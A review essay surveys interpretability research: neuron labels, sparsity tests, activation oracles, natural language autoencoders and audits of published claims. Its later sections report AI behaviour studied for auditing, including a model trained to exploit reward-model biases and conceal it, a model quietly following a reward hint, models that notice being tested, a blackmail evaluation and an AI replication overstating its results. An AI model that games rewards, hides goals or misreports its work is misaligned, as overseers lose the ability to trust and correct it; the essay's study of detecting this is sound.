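- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The predictions restored 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
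- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the weakest of these tests, because random text contains few near misses, such as passages about Utah for a "Colorado" neuron. Also, 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary text means little if the neuron is rarely active.

Simulation is a stronger test than the correlation OpenAI used in 2023, because the predicted values must work in place of the neuron's real activations inside the model. The percentage is a share of the damage the test can undo, which may be less than the total. If ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage, the test can undo at most 8 and the simulation undoes 6, the score is 75 per cent, although 4 of the original 10 units remain. The result applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that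 they can describe weaker activations less precisely, but they also find that the model depends on them less.

The synthesis result is hard to get from a description that fits only a few examples, because the new text has to activate the neuron more strongly than every natural example does. But the result shows only that the description contains one good way to activate the neuron. The new text may be as untypical of the neuron's usual inputs as the plain grey image was of the noise detector's.

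### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Neurons look cleaner when their poles are counted separately than when each neuron is counted as a whole. If a neuron's positive pole responds to shipwrecks and its negative pole to tax law, it adds two clean poles to the count, but the neuron as a unit still covers two subjects. If 90 per cent of poles are clean, meaning that they have one main role, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles are clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

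Cammarata's caveats are mostly about thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include steam engines and voyages in general. Whether it has one job depends on how many of the weaker activations a rater includes and how broadly the rater defines a job. The same neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs until the team noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only earlier words. Cammarata says that when he closely examines neurons with seemingly unrelated jobs, he usually finds a similar explanation. He warns against treating the percentage as precise, and says he restored it to the essay only because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

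The "boat" example corrects a real fault in the tool, but researchers who re-examine only the neurons that look messy will reclassify some of them as clean and never reclassify a clean-looking neuron as messy. A fair audit would re-examine the clean-looking neurons just as closely and include random directions as a control.

### Twenty-three more models

Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, has a commercial interest in the answer, so tests by outsiders are especially useful. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

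In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the share of neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron, and the other six were mixtures of experts.

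In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
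| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller absolute amount. If a small model's loss is 3.5 and a large one's is 2.0, the limit allows a rise of 0.10 for the small model and only 0.06 for the large one. This difference seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase, but comparing the models at the same absolute rise in loss would help to settle the question.

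Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain a preference between two verb forms. Keeping nearly all of the predictions of the largest Gemma 3 model takes about 286,000 neurons on every token. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read that many descriptions, so a set of neurons can be sparse and still be too large for someone trying to follow the model's reasoning.

inneratom-ai also question how sparse Goodfire's own model is. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each layer has 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chooses for a token, and Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320, or 7.8 per cent. They left untouched a further expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that shared expert too, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 per cent. A shared expert of 512 neurons would account for the figure, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18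 per cent. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. So the main claim of sparsity holds, but the headline number depends on what it leaves out.

The other objection from inneratom-ai is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, numbers will be among the tokens that most activate every neuron there, whatever the neuron itself computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They have not yet run this test on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over. Even if it does, a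 description of such a neuron could still be correct for every token the neuron receives, but it would be a mistake to credit the neuron with a distinction that the router makes.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by testingthewaters, argues that interpretability is most needed for surprising behaviour, so its methods should work on unusual inputs. It suggests testing them on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. As a simple baseline, it proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone who only reads the prompt. The post reports no experiments, but the baseline is good, because a neuron labelled "Colorado" that activates on a question about Denver adds little to what the reader already knows.

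### What the critics dispute

Several researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in October 2026, before Tigges and colleagues published their tests. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Neel Nanda calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. These objections, like Chris Potts's complaint that the essay is little more than a hunch, are mainly about how much can be concluded from the essay.

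Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. A neuron's label describes roughly when the neuron is active. Explaining a model's inner workings would also require showing how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

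The best-supported claim is that neurons are practical units for circuit studies. Arora and colleagues tested it by intervening on unmodified models from two families, and the claim doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a neuron means. There is also good evidence, from one model, that short descriptions can predict and partly replace a neuron's strong activations. This is enough to reject the belief that neurons in language models generally can't be described. The 90 per cent estimate will remain much less secure until people outside Goodfire repeat the ratings without knowing which units are neurons. inneratom-ai say they are preparing a labelling study of that estimate. The published tests cover too little of what a model computes, especially the weak activations and the combinations, to support the statement that neural networks are "already clean".

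### Clear neurons in a crowded residual stream

Even if MLP neurons are free of superposition, it may still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors expects this pattern only in well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since superposition would be unnecessary anywhere in a model with spare capacity. Superposition in the stream is plausible because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular.

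Linsefors doubts that correcting the interference would be worthwhile in a network with superposition everywhere. A rough calculation shows how quickly interference builds up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If a later neuron detects the output of one earlier neuron, which contributes 1 when active, and 10,000 unrelated neurons each contribute about 0.016 with a random sign, the unrelated contributions typically add up to √10,000 × 0.016, or about 1.6. This is more than the signal. Training can arrange the directions better than chance, and the nonlinearity can remove some of the noise, but further overlap inside the MLP blocks would make the problem worse.

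Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more under superposition. But the method may merge parts that should be separate or miss rare ones, so the count may be too low.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. But the problem they study would remain even if every unit had a clear meaning. The direct connection between two units in different layers depends on how much the first one's output direction overlaps with the direction the second one reads. When many directions share the residual stream, some overlap only because there isn't enough room to keep them all separate. Turner and colleagues call the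 resulting connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between learned features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Neurons write to the same kind of crowded residual stream, so a large weight could also connect two neurons that are never active together. Even if a researcher has well-tested labels for a "Colorado" neuron and a "ski resort" neuron, a large weight between them doesn't show that the model uses one to activate the other. To support that claim, the researcher would need to find ordinary text in which both are active, ablate the first and check whether the second changes.

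## Translating activations into text

A neuron's label describes when that neuron is active across many texts, but someone investigating a single odd answer wants to know what the model's activations contained when it gave that answer. Several methods now use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. The describing model can answer questions that nobody has trained a probe for, but it can also write a plausible answer when the activations don't contain one.

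### Asking questions about an activation

LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains the translator on examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes each example as consisting of activations, a question and an answer. For example, a prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate. The researchers save the target's activations and use them to train the translator to answer a question about the assistant's tone without seeing the prompt.

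In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

To use the oracle, a researcher writes a question preceded by one placeholder token for each activation. If v is the activation and h is the oracle's own residual-stream vector at the placeholder, the method replaces h with

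h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

after an early layer. The added vector points the same way as v but has the length of h, so activations of very different sizes all arrive on the same scale.

### What the prompt alone gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a translator's answers about a target model's activations contain anything that the input text does not. Earlier tests had asked questions such as which currency a country uses, with the country named in the target's prompt. Li and colleagues gave the prompt and the question to the same language model as plain text, without the activations. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 per cent over six kinds of fact, the same as LatentQA, which uses the activations. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 68 per cent for plain text and 61 per cent for LatentQA. The translator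 was a copy of the target, so it already contained the facts and could answer from the country's name alone.

They also trained a model to rebuild the prompt from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama again averaged 64 per cent when given the rebuilt text. LatentQA could therefore work by recovering the prompt, though this result doesn't show that it does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and names it as one reason that oracles are hard to evaluate.

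A better test needs facts that the target knows and the translator doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one version the attributes matched what a name might suggest. In a second version they shuffled the attributes between people, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made up. I have averaged their results for Llama over the six attributes:

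| Version | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LatentQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Everything made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patchscopes translates an activation into text by inserting it into a model that hasn't been trained for the task. Its scores are somewhat inflated because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of several outputs, one for each layer.

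LatentQA did well only when a stereotype would have helped. Given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, the translators produced answers that matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the model had learned.

In a further test, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the translator but not to the target. LatentQA's answers still matched those facts for 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, since the translator had probably learned a list of at most ten answers for each attribute. But a user who saw only the answers would have credited the target with facts it had never learned.

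### Secrets the translator has not learned

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data, because the original was not public. Their oracles for open models got about 14 per cent right, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained model, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. So a translator can recover some facts that are in neither the prompt nor its own training. The scores may be low partly because the fine-tuned target models had not stored the facts very robustly. They answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

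They also tested models trained to keep secrets. In one set, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had seen activations only from the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the words. It named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a task where Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

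In another test, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and gave the oracle the difference. Subtracting removes much of what the prompt contributes. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, the score given for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method did equally well.

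Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle often guesses wrongly and will usually give an answer even when it has little information. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found that the oracles' stated confidence was useless. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was much more informative. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

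### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. They trained it like this:

1. Give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and have it guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.
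2. Train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
3. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each new activation. Reward those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

The reconstructions accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after the second step, and this rose to 60 to 80 per cent by the end. As with a sparse autoencoder, the variation that isn't reconstructed could contain whatever an auditor is looking for.

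An activation can be reconstructed accurately from a false description. Suppose the target's activation is (1, 0) on French text and (0, 1) on English text. The verbalizer writes "this is about cats" for the French activation and "this is about dogs" for the English one, and the reconstructor learns to map each sentence back to its activation. The reconstruction is then perfect, even though both sentences are false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

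Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so reconstruction doesn't depend much on exact wording. This rules out some codes, but not the one about cats and dogs, which would still work in French.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tried to train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write false text from which activations could still be reconstructed. They trained one NLA in the normal way and another that started from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. The second reconstructed activations almost as well, accounting for 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent for the normal one. A judge model rated 0.7 per cent of the second NLA's claims as true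 of the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one. The normal NLA's figure was 21 per cent before it was trained for reconstruction, so that training had made it less accurate.

Even the false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, which probably explains much of this. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each guess, which covers the last token, it still reached 67 per cent. Training did remove content that was merely useless. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial guess, it disappeared within 100 steps.

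### How much of the text is invented

Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than these small ones. According to Zhang and Turner, 64 per cent of its claims about the theme of the text are true, compared with 28 per cent of claims that name something specific and 24 per cent of claims that give a detail. On a passage about Korean history, for example, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to check any single claim.

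Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who read only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

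Those error rates may overstate how often the claims are false of the activation. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions the plan is correct even though the text so far doesn't support it. Claims that the text contradicts are more clearly errors, and it would be more useful to count them separately. Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in three models they retrained, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

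The reward can also fail to encourage the verbalizer to include true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The correct description "horizontal" leaves only the first two possibilities, with errors of 0 and 4, but the average is still 2, so including it doesn't increase the reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that narrow down the possibilities. It kept most of the gain in usefulness with less growth in unsupported claims, although its reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

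In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by changing the method, such as by letting the NLA use several layers and token positions. More training is not a reliable remedy, since they found that long training could lower scores on some auditing tests after an early improvement.

### Editing the description

An NLA allows an unusual causal test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they added it strongly enough, the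 model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to matter for planning.

The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The researchers warn that the behaviour is fragile and that they could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

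Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer got those words from the activation. Someone who had seen only the prompt could also have written a description that mentions a reward, edited it and perhaps obtained a similar vector. Comparing the effects of the two vectors could test this.

Independent evidence can support a description without such an edit. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

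### Auditing for hidden objectives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. AI auditors with an NLA could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them.

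This is a useful result for an auditor, but it doesn't fully pass the test set by Li and colleagues. The researchers had made the NLA from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. Some descriptions named the study even on general prompts. To check whether that information came from the activations, one could run the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the information would be coming from the NLA's weights. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained at a later layer named individual biases but not the reward model behind them.

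When an NLA describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, the description may be based only on clues in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any token mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed such a suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the evaluation prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But the rewritten prompts also contain fewer clues that the text comes from a benchmark, so we would expect the rate to fall even if the NLA were only detecting those clues.

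### What a convincing test would include

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as cyber exploits against real people and systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An invented claim in a description could mislead such an investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then checking these with other methods, even if those take more work. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. In one evaluation, where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the relevant passage.

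Secret-word models would make a good test of whether a description comes from the activation. Researchers could give the same prompt to a model whose secret is "moon", a model whose secret is "gold" and the original model, which has no secret. A translator trained only on the original would then describe all three sets of activations. If its answer changes with the secret, neither the prompt nor what the translator learned in training can explain the change. Its answers for the original model would show how often it reports a secret when there is none. Researchers should also ask the same questions of a language model given only the prompt and the target's replies, to show what the activations add.

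Researchers should score each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does in checking whether a claim is both true of the activation and grounded in it. They should also count known facts that the description leaves out. For a claim about behaviour, they could remove the stated information from the real activation and check whether the target's answer changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. They should repeat this with claims they know the translator invented. If removing an invented claim changes the answer just as much, the intervention doesn't distinguish a true description from a false one.

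## How common the mistakes are in published work and what rules are proposed

There appears to be no reliable estimate of how many published claims about how neural networks work internally are wrong. Producing one would require repeating, with proper controls, the main experiments from a random sample of papers. Existing audits cover things that are easier to check, such as whether a paper states its assumptions or whether its wording is stronger than its evidence.

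### Unstated assumptions

The audit most directly concerned with causal claims is *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). Lin and Liu borrow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another must explain why their data point to that cause and not to a different one. Economists call this explanation an identification strategy. A researcher who patches attention heads, for instance, usually assumes that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway. That assumption probably failed for the direction in GPT-2's MLP block.

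Lin and Liu picked ten papers from four strands of research: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder judged each paper on four questions:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract name an identification strategy? | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Does the main text set out the assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does the paper run a test that could refute an assumption? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
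| Does it offer a score, such as faithfulness, in place of the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were mainly about how such scores can mislead. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of patching.

Two coders then judged 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found scores used in place of assumptions in 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. On the lower count, this happened in all six papers on sparse autoencoders, all three on causal abstraction, two of the seven on activation patching and eight of the remaining 14. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers who use activation patching more careful. That may be right, but seven abstracts are limited evidence for it.

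They also stress that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. You can't tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so only the ten papers in the first audit support the point. The two coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

A paper can also test an assumption without listing it. The audit does not credit Wang and colleagues with a test that could refute their account of the indirect-object circuit, but their completeness test was one, and it revealed large gaps. Completeness is the first assumption Lin and Liu list for activation patching. Lin and Liu also describe the circuit as having ten heads, when it has 26. The general finding that papers rarely spell out their assumptions seems sound, but the audit's counts are rough.

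Leaving an assumption unstated makes it harder to notice when it fails. For example, attributing behaviour to individual SAE latents usually assumes that the dictionary has recovered the model's own set of features. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Readers of the earlier SAE papers had no list of assumptions to check against this result.

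### Wording stronger than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared what papers say with what their methods can establish. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on Pearl's ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording, with 1 for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactual or mechanistic claims. The gap is

max(0, wording − method).

The claim "the model encodes tense" has a gap of 2 if its only support is a linear probe, because a linear probe is on rung 1 and "encodes" is on rung 3. An activation-patching result reported as "the circuit" has a gap of 1, because "the" can imply that there is no other circuit.

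Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 41.1 per cent had a gap of 1 and 12.4 per cent a gap of 2, a total of 53.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, at 35 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the labelling. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling with human oversight. When seven language models repeated it from fixed instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The instructions ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". They also put "encodes" on rung 3, which contradicts the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors. The checklist requires only evidence of association for that word, so an author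 could follow it faithfully and still get the largest possible gap.

The percentage measures how easily a reader could conclude more than the experiment showed. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as the share of findings that are untrustworthy.

### Running the code again

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads a project's report and runs its code. Of 30 interpretability projects, over 90 per cent failed at least one check on reproducibility and 80 per cent failed at least one on coherence. These aren't error rates for published papers, because AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, a failure in any one of three runs counted, and many failures were mundane, such as a missing software package.

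Some problems were more serious. An AI that replicated the indirect-object study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. In another AI-written project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts. A human-written project on removing concepts from models lacked the code for its reported probing and robustness tests.

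*Mechanist* (2026) had AI systems design experiments to test the main claims of 16 recent papers. The judges scored the quality of the systems' work, so the scores don't show how many of the claims held up.

Even a large replication project would struggle to sort papers into right and wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

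### What the proposed rules would catch

The simplest rule is to evaluate random samples, or all the data, and report the failures. Lan and colleagues recommend this because selected examples can mislead, a problem for which they cite a 2023 critique by the researcher Stephen Casper. If 5 per cent of a network's 10,000 neurons are easy to describe, an author has 500 to choose from, and a figure showing six of them gives no information about the other 9,500. The rule would catch an unrepresentative figure but not a wrong label, since a randomly chosen neuron can be mislabelled too.

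Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses. Their example begins with the claim that selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak. A better version predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. In the strongest version, ablating a curve neuron should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. This version also calls for ablating directions that combine several neurons. If that does more damage, the network relies more on combinations than on single neurons. This last step would test the assumption that neurons are the units of meaning, which most of the other rules don't address.

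*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four kinds, which need different remedies:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of text gives a different circuit | Repeat the analysis, report the spread and correct for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | A single direction is a poor fit for days of the week that lie on a circle | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
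| Non-identifiability | Two algorithms for XOR fit the same network perfectly | Report both, or find an experiment that separates them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe's accuracy becomes a claim about what the network computes | Measure what the claim is about, or weaken the claim |

The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem. It treats an explanation e as a simpler stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions about it. The researcher chooses the questions q, the kinds of explanation to consider and a measure of error D. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error,

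L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer).

In the umbrella network, suppose the questions are about neuron A's activation on "rain today" and "sun today". The explanations "A detects the word rain" and "A detects rain unless the report says no" both have an error of zero. Adding "no rain today" raises the first explanation's average error to 1/3 and leaves the second at zero. Removing questions or adding more of the same kind can't separate two explanations that both fit perfectly.

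The paper therefore recommends that researchers state what they are explaining and on which inputs, how much error remains, whether other explanations fit as well, how uncertain the result is and how far it extends. It also recommends comparing the result with randomized controls. This needn't take much computation, since 20 random copies of a network are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

Lin and Liu propose five rules for causal claims:

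1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the identification strategy.
3. Number the assumptions and give the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

These rules would help a reader spot a patch that might work through a dormant pathway, but they would be little help in spotting a label fitted to only 20 examples if its author claims only a correlation.

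### "Neuron 7 detects sarcasm"

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A researcher looks through 10,000 neurons in a chatbot, notices that 18 of the 20 texts that most strongly activate neuron 7 are sarcastic product reviews, and writes down "neuron 7 detects sarcasm". So far her evidence covers only those 20 texts, and among so many neurons, one might show this pattern by chance.

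She turns the note into a prediction that could fail: on new reviews, the neuron will be active when the review is sarcastic and inactive when it is sincere. She then collects 1,000 reviews, 50 of them sarcastic. The neuron is active on 40 of the sarcastic ones but also on 95 sincere ones, so only 30 per cent of the reviews that activate it are sarcastic. Many of the sincere ones gush about the product. To test whether the neuron responds to gushing, she has colleagues who don't know her hypothesis find 100 new reviews of each of four kinds. These are the percentages that activate neuron 7:

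| | Exaggerated praise | No exaggerated praise |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 90 | 15 |
| Sincere | 80 | 5 |

Exaggerated praise makes a difference of 75 points and sarcasm a difference of 10, so she changes the label. She also repeats the search in 20 copies of the model with random weights, where the best neuron shows a difference of 40 points, so the finding depends on something the model learned.

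This is still a correlation. To test for a causal effect, she asks the model whether new reviews are sarcastic. For sarcastic reviews with exaggerated praise, its answer is yes 60 per cent of the time. When she replaces neuron 7's activation with its activation on plainly worded versions of those reviews, this falls to 48 per cent. Changing any of 100 other neurons by a similar amount lowers it by at most 2 points. Patching neuron 7's activation from the exaggerated reviews into the plain versions hardly changes the answers, so the neuron contributes to the judgement but isn't enough to produce it.

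If she had gone straight from the 20 texts to the patching experiment, she would have seen neuron 7 affect judgements of sarcasm and taken this as confirmation of the wrong label. The test on new reviews, which took less work than patching, led her to correct the label.

She can now defend a longer statement: "In English product reviews, neuron 7 usually responds to exaggerated praise, sincere or not. It and other parts of this model contribute to classifying a review as sarcastic. We have not tested other kinds of text." She would also have to compare the neuron with directions that combine several neurons before saying that it is a natural unit.

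### Exploration and unattainable standards

Few researchers would have looked at neuron 7 if every first observation needed this much work. The people proposing rules mostly accept this objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the field can revise, and warn against treating them as a checklist of correctness. Other researchers can cite an exploratory result without its caveats, so the original paper needs to label it clearly as exploratory.

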